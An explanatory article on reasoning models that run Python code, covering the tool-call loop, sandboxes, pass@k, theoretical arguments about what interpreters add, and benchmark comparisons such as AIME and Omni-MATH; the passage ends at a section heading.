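# Reasoning models that run code to improve their answers: what they gain and how they can be overseen

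## How a model reasons with a code interpreter

A large language model is a program that continues text, which it processes as tokens (words or fragments of words). Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. This includes the user's question, the developer's instructions and everything the model has written so far.

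Language models did poorly on multi-step problems when they answered immediately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 15.6% on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and 46.9% when the prompt led it to write out intermediate steps. Both figures appear in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024). These written steps are called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for one.

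Models still struggle with long calculations, because each written step is another chance to make a mistake. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) roughly estimate in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right. A three-line Python loop gets all fifty right. A code interpreter is a program, usually Python, that runs code the model writes and returns the output. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and running code. In text-only reasoning, it can write at any length but can't run code.

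### The loop

A model can only produce tokens, so it runs a program by making a tool call, a request written as a block of code between agreed markers. The surrounding software, often called the harness, stops the model at the closing marker, sends the code to the interpreter and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from there.

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) described the procedure in *ToRA*, an early system of this kind for mathematics. The model writes a passage of reasoning. If the passage contains a final answer in a box, the attempt ends. Otherwise the model writes a program, the interpreter runs it, and the harness adds the reasoning, program and output to the record before the next round begins. In their experiments, each attempt was limited to three executions. The whole record of an attempt is called a trajectory.

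The model has to be interrupted after a block of code because the most likely continuation is a heading for the output followed by text that looks like output, and the model will write both if it isn't stopped. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in models that were trained only on tool-using examples and then run without a tool. They wrote programs, made up the results and continued reasoning from them.

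Cheng and colleagues also put the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the situation is a triple $s_t = (x, H_t, E_t)$, where $x$ is the problem, $H_t$ the history so far and $E_t$ the state of the sandbox, the restricted computing environment in which the code runs. The model produces an action $a_t$. If the action is code, the sandbox returns an output $o_t$ (printed text, or an error message), and the next state is

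$$s_{t+1} = (x,\; H_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t,\; E_{t+1}),$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". If the action is prose, it simply joins the history. Forbid code altogether and what remains is text-only reasoning.

The model reads $x$ and $H_t$ but not $E_t$, so it learns what the sandbox contains only from what its programs print. In practice the history is a list of messages, each holding text, a tool call or a tool result, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it. In the plain version of the loop, this list only grows. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026), which proposes a way for models to prune it, explains that old reasoning and raw outputs stay in the prompt and take up a fixed budget until the context runs out. A single program that prints a hundred thousand lines can use up the context and end the attempt, unless the harness cuts the output short.

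Sandboxes vary widely in how tightly they restrict code, and this determines what a tool call can access or change beyond the problem itself. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, removes only the Python built-in functions that open files, import modules or execute further code. Other sandboxes isolate an entire virtual machine and let the model run almost any code inside it.

### One problem, by argument and by program

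Take a small question: how many whole numbers $n$ from 1 to 1,000 make $n^2 + 1$ divisible by 5?

A text-only solution might go like this. Only the remainder when $n$ is divided by 5 matters. If that remainder is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, then $n^2$ leaves remainder 0, 1, 4, 4 or 1, respectively. For $n^2 + 1$ to be divisible by 5, $n^2$ must leave remainder 4, so $n$ must leave remainder 2 or 3. The numbers from 1 to 1,000 form 200 consecutive blocks of five, each containing two such numbers, so the answer is 400.

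With an interpreter, the model can instead write this:

```python
hits = []
for n in range(1, 1001):
    if (n**2 + 1) % 5 == 0:
        hits.append(n)
print(len(hits))
```

The sandbox returns 400, the harness pastes "400" into the context, and the model reports it.

The argument explains why the count is two-fifths of the range, since two of the five possible remainders work. The same reasoning covers a range up to $10^{100}$ just as easily. The program only establishes that the count is 400. That is enough for this finite question, because the program has checked every case, but the output doesn't show why the count is 400. If the question had been about all whole numbers, a thousand successes would have been evidence but not proof.

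Code and prose reasoning can also build on each other. If the model's next call prints the first ten entries of `hits`, it gets 2, 3, 7, 8, 12, 13, 17, 18, 22 and 23. All of these leave a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 5, and the model can go back to prose to prove that the pattern holds in general. People who build these systems hope for this kind of alternation.

A code interpreter guarantees that a program runs as written, but the model still has to write a program that fits the problem. Cheng and colleagues show an attempt by Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, at a counting problem whose correct answer is 88. The model first reasoned in prose to 75.625, which is impossible for a count. Late in the attempt, it made its only tool call, running code that hard-coded the same faulty assumptions. Integer division silently dropped the fraction, and the model answered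 75.

### Fresh and persistent sandboxes

After a program finishes, the harness can discard the sandbox's contents or keep them. With a fresh sandbox, every call starts with no variables, so $E_{t+1}$ is the same blank state each time. A persistent sandbox keeps variables, functions and imported libraries for the next call, as a notebook does. After counting `hits`, the model can get its first ten entries with one more line in a persistent sandbox. In a fresh sandbox, that line fails because `hits` no longer exists, and the model must write the loop again.

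Persistence also saves space in the context window. *CaveAgent* (2026), a system built around this, keeps large tables and graphs in Python as variables, so the context holds only what the model prints from them.

*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models use what persists in a sandbox, on 240 tasks with simulated calendars, maps, delivery and similar services. It took the code that GPT-5.4 had written in a persistent sandbox and reran each piece in a blank one, where 61% of the pieces failed because they needed an earlier variable, import or function. In eight like-for-like comparisons on two other models, persistence raised the pass rate every time, but only by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, and several of those gains are within the variation between runs. Claude models did slightly better with fresh sandboxes than with the full persistent system. The clearest benefit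 came in follow-up questions, where the full system cut requests to the simulated services from 27–31 to 4–8 because it still had the data from the earlier question.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that a later call can use a stale variable whose value no longer means what the model takes it to mean. They think this is less of a problem for models than for people using notebooks, because the history lists every call in order. That is fair, but a reader who wants to check a one-line call may have to trace a variable back twenty calls.

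A model can also come to depend on one kind of sandbox. May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* with a puzzle in which the model inspects items whose values and weights are hidden, then chooses the most valuable set under a weight limit. They trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on solutions recorded in a persistent sandbox and another on solutions recorded in a fresh one, then ran each copy in both. When a single program could make up to 80 tool requests, the copy trained on persistence reached 77% of the best possible value in the persistent sandbox. In the fresh one it reached 61%, kept rebuilding its list of items, and used 4.4 times as many tokens.

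With a limit of 25 requests per program, the same copy scored 0.66 in the persistent sandbox and 0.07 in the fresh one. In the fresh sandbox, the limit stopped the inspection partway, the reset erased the unfinished list, and the model started again from the top. On average it made 681 inspections to see about 26 different items. This happened even though the prompt stated which kind of sandbox the model was using. These averages cover only 25 puzzles, but the collapse recurred with other training runs and two other base models. A model's score with a code interpreter therefore depends partly on the interpreter, and two such scores may not be comparable if the sandboxes differ.

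Models can use the same sandbox in different ways. Cheng and colleagues gave two open models the same persistent environment. GPT-OSS-120B used it on 99.7% of problems, writing short snippets that built on one another. MiniMax-M2.7 used it on 66.4% and tended to write longer programs that repeated earlier definitions, even though the environment had kept them.

### From a single program to a loop

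*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for program-aided language models, gave OpenAI's code model Codex a few worked examples in which each step of a word problem was a line of Python: `tennis_balls = 5`, then `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, then a line that adds them. For a new problem, the model wrote a program in the same style. The interpreter ran the program once, and its output became the final answer without going back to the model.

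PAL solved 72.0% of GSM8K, while the same Codex model with an ordinary chain of thought solved 65.6%, so the interpreter added 6.4 percentage points. The 15-point gain in the paper's abstract is over PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model that scored 56.9%. The gap widened when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. The model then solved 61.2% of the problems with programs and 23.1% with chains of thought. They also compared 25 pairs of chains of thought, each pair answering the same question with small and large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so the main problem was arithmetic.

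Gao and colleagues also tested whether writing code helps when the code isn't run. They had the model write Python and then work out the result itself, without an interpreter. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems this way, so writing code did little good on its own.

Within weeks, Chen and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method, which they called program-of-thoughts prompting. They measured an average gain of about 12 percentage points over chain of thought across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. The largest gains, around 20 points, came on two financial sets with many large numbers. They also tested an external calculator that corrected the equations in an ordinary chain of thought. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 63.1% to 65.4%, while whole programs reached 71.6%. They attribute the calculator's smaller gain to the rigid way its corrections had to be inserted afterwards.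 That explanation seems right, and it supports letting the model express the entire calculation as code.

Chen and colleagues also used an early form of the loop. In one problem about two trains, the program returned 2.05, the number of hours until the trains met. The answer had to be a time of day, so the researchers passed the 2.05 back to the model, which turned it into a clock time in prose.

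In 2023, Gou and colleagues trained the open ToRA models on trajectories in which text, code and output alternate, so the models routinely use the output of their code as they continue reasoning. The 34-billion-parameter version solved 50.8% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 42.5% for GPT-4 with a text-only chain of thought. The written reasoning helped, as a 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.6% with it and 36.8% without it.

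OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025 and since removed from ChatGPT, brought the loop into a widely used product. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach the models when to call tools as well as how. The models' system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes tool calls, including calls to Python, as part of the chain of thought. Fortune (2025) reported that in the launch demonstration o3 ran Python on mathematics and coding problems without being prompted to, and that nobody had yet independently verified OpenAI's results.

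Models with access to a code interpreter do not always use it. When Cheng and colleagues offered a Python sandbox to two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard competition problems, the smaller model averaged 0.07 calls per attempt and the larger made almost none.

### Counting correct answers

Most results in this field are percentages, but they do not all measure the same thing. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right when it attempts each one once. Because a model's output is partly random, researchers often sample several attempts per problem and average the results.

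One can also take a majority vote over several attempts, submitting the most frequent answer. Voting can change how two methods compare. When Gao and colleagues voted over 40 attempts per problem on GSM8K, PAL's score rose from 72.0% to 80.4%, and the same model's score with chains of thought rose from 65.6% to 78.0%. The interpreter's lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, though, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on Codex, shows that putting the observed success rate in its place gives values that are too low on average. The usual remedy is to sample $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

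$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three are right. Pass@1 is 0.30. The chance of drawing two wrong attempts is 7/10 × 6/9, or about 0.47, so pass@2 is about 0.53. Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula, $1 - (1 - p)^5$ with $p = 0.3$, would have given 0.83.

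So the same model scores 30% or 92% on the same problem, depending on $k$. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a critique of how people misapply the measure, points out that the calculation assumes the attempts are independent draws from the model and $n$ is reasonably large compared with $k$. The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Without such a check, a user with these ten attempts could only choose the most common answer, which would be wrong if four of the seven wrong attempts agreed.

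## Mathematical arguments that running code extends what a model can solve

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@5,000 of more than 99%. If further training raises its pass@1 to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, but arguably it could already solve the problem. Extending what a model can solve means adding problems that it practically never solved before, however many attempts it made. The mathematical case for code interpreters starts from an argument that training on text alone can't do this.

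### The invisible leash

The training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Invisible Leash* that this training can only change the probabilities of solutions the model could already produce.

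Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model (the model before this training) writes the text $y$ when given problem $x$, and let $C$ be the set of correct texts. The support of the base model is the set of correct texts it has any chance of writing:

$$\text{supp}(q) = \{\, y \in C : q(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that $\text{supp}(\pi) \subseteq \text{supp}(q)$, where $\pi$ is the model after training. They use induction on the updates. Training begins with the base model, so the two supports are equal at the start. Each update uses only texts sampled from the current model. A text with probability zero is never sampled, so it never receives a reward, and the update leaves its probability at zero.

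However, a language model's last step is a softmax, a function that gives every token a probability above zero, so every text has a probability above zero too. The support is then the whole of $C$ both before and after training, and the theorem rules nothing out. Given unlimited attempts, even an untrained model would eventually produce a correct solution. Exact zeros can arise when the sampling software discards the least likely tokens, but training can change which tokens those are. The proof also treats each text separately, but the same parameters determine every text's probability, so rewarding one solution changes the probability of others, including some the model has never sampled.

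Wu and colleagues acknowledge the point about the softmax and define a more practical notion, the empirical support at a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(q) = \{\, y \in C : q(y \mid x) > \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number, such as one in 10,000, below which a solution is too rare for training to find. Detecting smaller probabilities takes more attempts. If $k$ independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success on each attempt is below about $3/k$, which is 0.037% for 8,192 attempts.

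Training can add solutions to the empirical support, so the question becomes how many. Wu and colleagues derive a limit. Suppose the base model gives a solution a probability of at most $\tau$, and training has so far kept the model within a distance $\delta$ of the base model (measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). If the algorithm adds no deliberate exploration, the next update can raise the solution's probability to at most

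$$e^{\beta}\left(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the update favors rewarded texts. They conclude that rare solutions stay negligible. But with $\tau = 0.0001$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 0.38. A solution that appeared once in 10,000 attempts could appear in more than a third of them without violating it.

Reweighting alone can greatly raise a model's success rate. The idealized form of this training multiplies the probability of every correct text by $e^\beta$, then rescales all probabilities to add up to one. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and $e^\beta$ is 999, the trained model succeeds half the time. The current version of the paper, which Wu and colleagues retitled *The Invisible Leash?*, no longer contains the theorem about support. It includes a proof that idealized reweighting can lift rare solutions over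 the threshold and never lowers pass@k for any $k$.

The rest is mostly an experimental finding. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B, a small model with unusually long reinforcement training, with its base model, allowing thousands of attempts per question. Both models solved 2,400 questions, only the trained model solved another 36, and only the base model solved another 163. Idealized reweighting can't cause such losses, so they must come from something it leaves out, such as the shared parameters or the limited number of samples, though chance in the test itself also accounts for some. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, the base model's pass@1 was 0.000 to three decimal places, but it solved 90% of them within 4,096 attempts. The trained model solved 88% on the first attempt. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether anyone would have made 4,096 attempts with the base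 model.

### The random-oracle proof

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that a code interpreter removes the leash. They compare a text-only model, with probabilities $q_{\text{text}}$, with the same model connected to a tool, with probabilities $p_{\text{tool}}$. Their theorem is that for some threshold $\varepsilon$ and some family of problems, the empirical support of the text-only model is strictly smaller:

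$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(q_{\text{text}}) \subsetneq \text{supp}_\varepsilon(p_{\text{tool}}).$$

They count all texts here, including incorrect ones. The proof has to establish that the tool adds something and that nothing drops out.

To show that the tool adds something, Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary black box from cryptography. It answers each new query with $m$ random bits and gives the same answer whenever the query is repeated. Suppose that solving a problem requires the oracle's answer to a particular query. A model connected to the oracle can ask. A text-only model has to guess, and its guess is right with probability $2^{-m}$. If the models are otherwise identical, a solution $y^*$ that contains the answer satisfies

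$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = 2^{-m} \, p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x).$$

If a model that can run code writes a particular solution half the time, and the answer is 20 bits long, the same model without code execution writes that solution about once in two million attempts. The gap grows without limit as the answer gets longer.

The calculation is correct, but a random oracle is a poor stand-in for Python. The oracle holds information that a model could not recover by reasoning, while a Python program's output usually follows from its code and inputs. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealization of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that a model could in principle work through in writing. The proof applies better to a search engine or a private database than to a code interpreter.

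Lin and Xu argue that giving a model a tool removes no solutions from its support, because the model can still write any text-only solution by never calling the tool. This is true of plain support, which includes every solution with a probability above zero. But their theorem is about empirical support, which requires a minimum probability, and the argument fails there because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a text-only solution has probability 0.002 and the threshold is 0.001. If the model is then connected to an interpreter, calls it in 60% of attempts and otherwise writes as before, the solution's probability falls to 0.0008, and it is no longer in the empirical support.

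Lin and Xu assume that a model can ignore a tool without losing accuracy. Such a model could exist, but actual models do what their training has made likely, and some become less accurate when offered a tool.

This can be fixed by having the user switch the tool off for half of all attempts, instead of relying on the model to ignore it. Every text-only solution then keeps at least half its original probability, so a solution whose probability was above $\varepsilon$ is still above $\varepsilon/2$. In terms of pass@k, $2k$ attempts split evenly between the two modes succeed at least as often as $k$ text-only attempts. No text-only solution is lost, although twice as many attempts are needed, and the random-oracle example still shows that a tool holding outside information can add solutions.

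Even then, the base model still constrains what training can achieve. Reinforcement learning with an interpreter starts from what the base model writes when given one, and reweights it. Search is a useful comparison because a search tool does hold information the model lacks. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool and tested it on 100 questions that require two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77. The trained model solved 81, which included five new questions and all but one of the original 77. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, both models solved 84.

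Zhai and colleagues describe the search result as a genuine expansion of what the model can do. That seems too strong for a five-to-one split, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven about a fifth of the time. A question with no success in 64 attempts could also have a success rate of up to 4.6%, by the same 95% standard as above. Zhai and colleagues themselves attribute the improvement to reweighting, meaning that training made the model favor strategies the base model already had, particularly those that made better use of what the searches returned.

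### Counting tokens

Lin and Xu's other theorem fits code interpreters much better, because it concerns the length of a solution. They group texts by strategy, so that two texts belong together if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible for a model under a token budget $B$ if the model has any chance of writing a version of it that costs at most $B$ tokens. The cost includes the prompt, everything the model writes, and whatever passes to and from the tool. In symbols, with $[y]$ for the strategy that text $y$ carries out and $M$ for the model,

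$$[y] \in \text{supp}_B(M) \iff \text{some } y' \in [y] \text{ has } M(y' \mid x) > 0 \text{ and } \text{cost}(y') \le B.$$

Lin and Xu's main example is a loop that checks every number up to 10 million. The program takes a few dozen tokens to write, and raising the limit only adds digits. A text-only model following the same strategy has to write out every check, which takes 100 million tokens at ten tokens per check. In their own experiments, Lin and Xu capped responses at 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 checks.

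They give similar comparisons for dynamic programming, graph search and large systems of linear equations. The last comparison is less clear-cut than it looks, because the program is short only if the sandbox already holds the coefficients, as in CaveAgent, or a formula generates them. One line of Python solves a system with 1,000 equations and 1,000 unknowns, but the system has a million coefficients. If they appear in the problem statement, the prompt takes at least a million tokens, and the model has to copy them all into its program.

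Lin and Xu's theorem can't be true as worded. It claims that for any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems, there is a problem size at which the model with a tool has strictly more feasible strategies for any token budget $B$. No single size can work for every budget. If the size is 10 million checks and each check takes ten tokens, a budget of slightly over 100 million tokens is enough to write them all out. The theorem should instead say that for every budget, there is a problem size too large to write out within it, which at ten tokens per check is any size above $B/10$. Their proof chooses the size after the budget, so it supports this corrected version.

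Lin and Xu again assume that a model can ignore the tool without any disadvantage, but here the assumption is nearly harmless. A strategy that fits the budget needs only a probability above zero to be feasible, so a text-only strategy remains feasible even if the tool makes it less likely. The tool's description takes up part of the prompt, however, which can make a text-only strategy too long for the budget. Giving the model with the tool a slightly larger budget fixes this.

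The repaired theorem is sound, but it counts strategies rather than problems, and a problem may have several strategies. In the earlier question about $n^2 + 1$ and divisibility by 5, a text-only model doesn't need to write out 10 million checks, because the argument from remainders takes one paragraph for any range. A loop of $10^{15}$ checks is also short to write, but it would run for about three years at 10 million checks per second. With an interpreter, the limit is the program's running time instead of the length of the text, which helps enormously with some strategies and not at all with others.

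### What a long chain of thought can compute

To show that an interpreter makes more *problems* feasible, one has to prove that every text-only solution is long, including solutions nobody has thought of. This can be done with results on the computing power of transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models.

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of consecutive steps of computation before it produces a token. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) recounts how theorists have shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. Writing a chain of thought removes this restriction, because each new token triggers another pass through the layers,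 and that pass can use everything written so far as memory.

How much this adds depends on the length of the chain. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while a number proportional to the length itself allows some kinds of step-by-step computation that appear to be out of reach otherwise. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by such a power.

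Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, build on more precise bounds by Merrill and Sabharwal. These bounds compare transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Write $\text{CoT}(r)$ for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing on the order of $r$ tokens, and $\text{TIME}(r)$ for those a Turing machine can solve in on the order of $r$ steps. For inputs of length $n$, and $r$ at least as large as $n$,

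$$\text{TIME}(r) \subseteq \text{CoT}(r) \subseteq \text{TIME}(r^2), \text{ up to logarithmic factors in the last term.}$$

The left-hand inclusion settles the question that the random-oracle proof left open. For any program, some transformer can compute the same output from the same inputs in text, using roughly one token per elementary step. An interpreter therefore doesn't make anything new computable.

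The right-hand inclusion gives a version of the token-budget theorem for problems. A transformer that writes on the order of $n^2$ tokens can do no more than a Turing machine can do in about $n^4$ steps. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that some problems take more steps than that but can be solved in $n^5$. No text-only transformer can solve those problems with $n^2$ tokens. If the sandbox lets programs run long enough, a model with an interpreter can solve them by writing only a fixed program and a copy of the input, so its token count grows in proportion to $n$. These problems may look nothing like the ones people give to language models.

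Le and colleagues also prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ (here a small number, not a threshold) and any reasonable $r$, some problems are in $\text{CoT}(r^{1+\varepsilon})$ but not in $\text{CoT}(r)$. So for any fixed budget, there are problems that a text-only model can't solve but some transformer with a longer chain can.

All of these results assume idealized transformers that accept inputs of any length, calculate with more precision as the text grows, and make no errors. Real models have a finite context window. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example. A computation of 10 million steps, at one token per step, would fill that window 39 times.

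The errors that build up over fifty additions also become overwhelming at this length. A model that gets each of 10 million steps right 99.999% of the time has about a $10^{-44}$ chance of making no errors. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches them, which is too pessimistic for reasoning models that check their work. An interpreter carries out the same steps without these errors and without the model having to write each step out. The theory therefore suggests that, for calculations, running code mainly improves reliability and reduces how much text the model has to generate.

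### Writing the right program

None of this shows that a particular model will use an interpreter well. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* cautions that proving a transformer can solve a problem in a certain number of steps doesn't prove that training will teach it to. Lin and Xu's definition of feasibility has a similar gap, because it requires only a positive probability of writing the program, and the softmax gives every program one. By this definition, a model with random parameters and an interpreter can feasibly solve any problem that some short program solves.

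A stricter definition would require the model to write a suitable program with probability at least $\varepsilon$. That probability depends on the model, and a simple calculation shows how much rests on it. Let $s$ be the chance that a model sets up a calculation correctly in prose, $e$ its chance of an error at each step, and $N$ the number of steps. Let $r$ now stand for the chance that it writes a correct program and reads the output correctly. If errors are independent and stay uncorrected, running code gives the better chance of a correct answer when

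$$r > s\,(1-e)^N.$$

If a model gets one step in a thousand wrong, its chance of carrying out every step correctly, $(1-e)^N$, is 0.95 for 50 steps and 0.007 for 5,000. Even a poor programmer therefore does better with the interpreter on the 5,000-step calculation. With only 50 steps, the model does worse with the interpreter if its programs are even 6% less likely to be right than its set-up in prose.

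The two chances also aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem will usually misunderstand it in Python too. This happened with the counting problem from Cheng and colleagues, where the model coded its own faulty assumptions. The theorems give no values for $r$ or $s$, so comparing them in practice takes experiments that run models with and without an interpreter, which Lin and Xu also did.

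## Comparisons of the same model with and without code

### Two problems out of thirty

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong school students. It has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. Contestants may not use calculators.

On the 2025 problems, o4-mini scored 92.7% without tools. With Python it scored 99.5%, OpenAI reported at the launch, and a majority vote over eight attempts got all 30 problems right. OpenAI says o3 improved similarly, scoring 98.4% with Python. A later OpenAI chart shows that with tools, o4-mini scored 98.7% on the 2024 problems and o3 scored 95.2%.

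Python raised o4-mini's score on AIME 2025 by 6.8 points, or about two problems. It also removed more than nine-tenths of the model's errors, which fell from 7.3% to 0.5%. The test is too easy to show whether the benefit is small or large, because no tool could have added more than 7.3 points. GPT-5 has even less room to improve, since it scored 94.6% without tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*. Scores this high also don't rank models reliably. In the chart with the 2024 results, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b, scored 98.7% on AIME 2025 and the larger, gpt-oss-120b, scored 97.9%, a difference of about a quarter of a problem.

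OpenAI warns against comparing scores with Python to those of models without tools, because a computer makes AIME much easier. This is a good reason not to rank o4-mini with Python above another model without it. But when the same model takes the exam both ways, the comparison is meant to measure how much easier the computer makes it. The 6.8-point gain therefore depends as much on AIME as on o4-mini.

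The launch post also includes a worked example, which is less favorable to Python than it looks. The task is to construct a polynomial of degree 19 with several required properties and then compute its value at 19. OpenAI shows o3 getting this right with Python and the older o1 getting it wrong in text. The decisive step was choosing the polynomial, and o3 did that in prose, by recognizing that the Dickson polynomials, a classical family, had the required properties. It then used Python to evaluate the polynomial, but three of its six calls only reprinted the number, imported libraries or inserted commas. An interpreter would not have corrected o1's answer, because o1 chose an unsuitable polynomial and computed its 25-digit value correctly.

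### Up to 256 attempts per problem

Lin and Xu used a weaker model and harder problems, which leaves more room for a difference. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with access to Python. They tested it on both years of AIME and on 512 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The 512 were the hardest ones whose answers a program can check reliably. Each model made 256 attempts per problem, of at most 16,384 tokens each.

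The table gives pass@k in percent, with the tool-using model first and the text-only model second.

| Attempts (k) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH, 512 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 51.3 / 35.9 |
| 8 | 88.3 / 80.5 | 87.9 / 72.6 | 68.7 / 51.5 |
| 64 | 93.1 / 86.5 | 95.0 / 79.8 | 78.0 / 62.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

On the Omni-MATH problems, the model did about as well with one attempt using Python as with eight attempts without it, and eight attempts with Python matched about 256 without. It did better with Python at every number of attempts. On AIME, the gap at 256 attempts was two problems in one year and three in the other, so most of the evidence comes from Omni-MATH.

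Lin and Xu also found that, of the 512 problems, the tool-using model solved 79 (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. That difference is far too lopsided to be chance. But by the same 95% standard as before, a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. Luck also matters with that many attempts, since 256 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 23% of the time.

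The larger difficulty is that the two models differ in training as well as in tool use. Lin and Xu label the tool-using model as trained by reinforcement learning and the text-only one as Qwen3-8B, the model as Alibaba released it. They also trained a text-only copy on the same problems and plot its accuracy during training, but they don't use it in the pass@k comparison. The gap therefore combines the effects of the interpreter and the training.

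Comparing against the original model makes sense for their question, which was whether a trained model with Python solves problems that the original can't solve in many attempts. But this comparison doesn't isolate what Python adds.

How much this matters probably depends on $k$, the number of attempts, because Wu and colleagues found that training on text helps less when a model gets many attempts. A text-only copy with the same training would probably have closed part of the 15-point gap at one attempt and less of the 14-point gap at 256 attempts.

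The token limit is a separate problem that affects every row of the table. Text-only reasoning on hard problems is long, and an attempt that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong. Cheng and colleagues allowed 80,000 tokens and measured 82.5% on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking without any tool. Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size, scored only 68.4% with training and Python, though the comparison is loose because Qwen3-4B-Thinking is a later model. Training under a limit can also teach a model to finish within it, and the released Qwen3-8B had not been trained under this one.

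### Problems that don't look computational

Lin and Xu tested whether Python helps only on problems that a standard algorithm solves. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each of the 512 problems with an outline of its solution, and had it score the problem's "algorithmic friendliness" from 1 to 5. A problem scored 5 is a textbook exercise for a known algorithm. A 3 needs a significant mathematical insight before computation becomes useful, and a 1 can't be solved by computation, for example because it asks for a formal proof.

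The gap was widest among problems scored 4 or 5, but the tool-using model still led by about 9 points at 256 attempts on problems scored 2.5 or lower. Lin and Xu conclude that the interpreter does more than calculate.

They may be right, but the 9 points don't establish it, because some of those points may come from the training and the token limit. The score also describes the solution Gemini was shown, and a model may reach the answer another way. The researchers selected all 512 problems because a program can check the answer, so none requires the model to produce a proof. If a problem's official solution is a page of abstract argument and its answer is $\sqrt{3}$, a model can find 1.732 by numerical experiment, recognize it as $\sqrt{3}$ and get full marks.

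One of Lin and Xu's own examples comes close to this. The problem asks for the largest number $\lambda$ that satisfies a condition on the roots of certain cubic equations. The model found $\sqrt{3}$ in prose, from one convenient choice of coefficients, before it ran any code. Each of its three programs then computed the roots for one more choice. None gave a ratio smaller than $\sqrt{3}$, which weakly supports the guess, but the model remarked that the results weren't helping and went back to algebra. Lin and Xu nevertheless present the solution as a case of exploring with code and then constructing a proof.

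### When offering Python lowers accuracy

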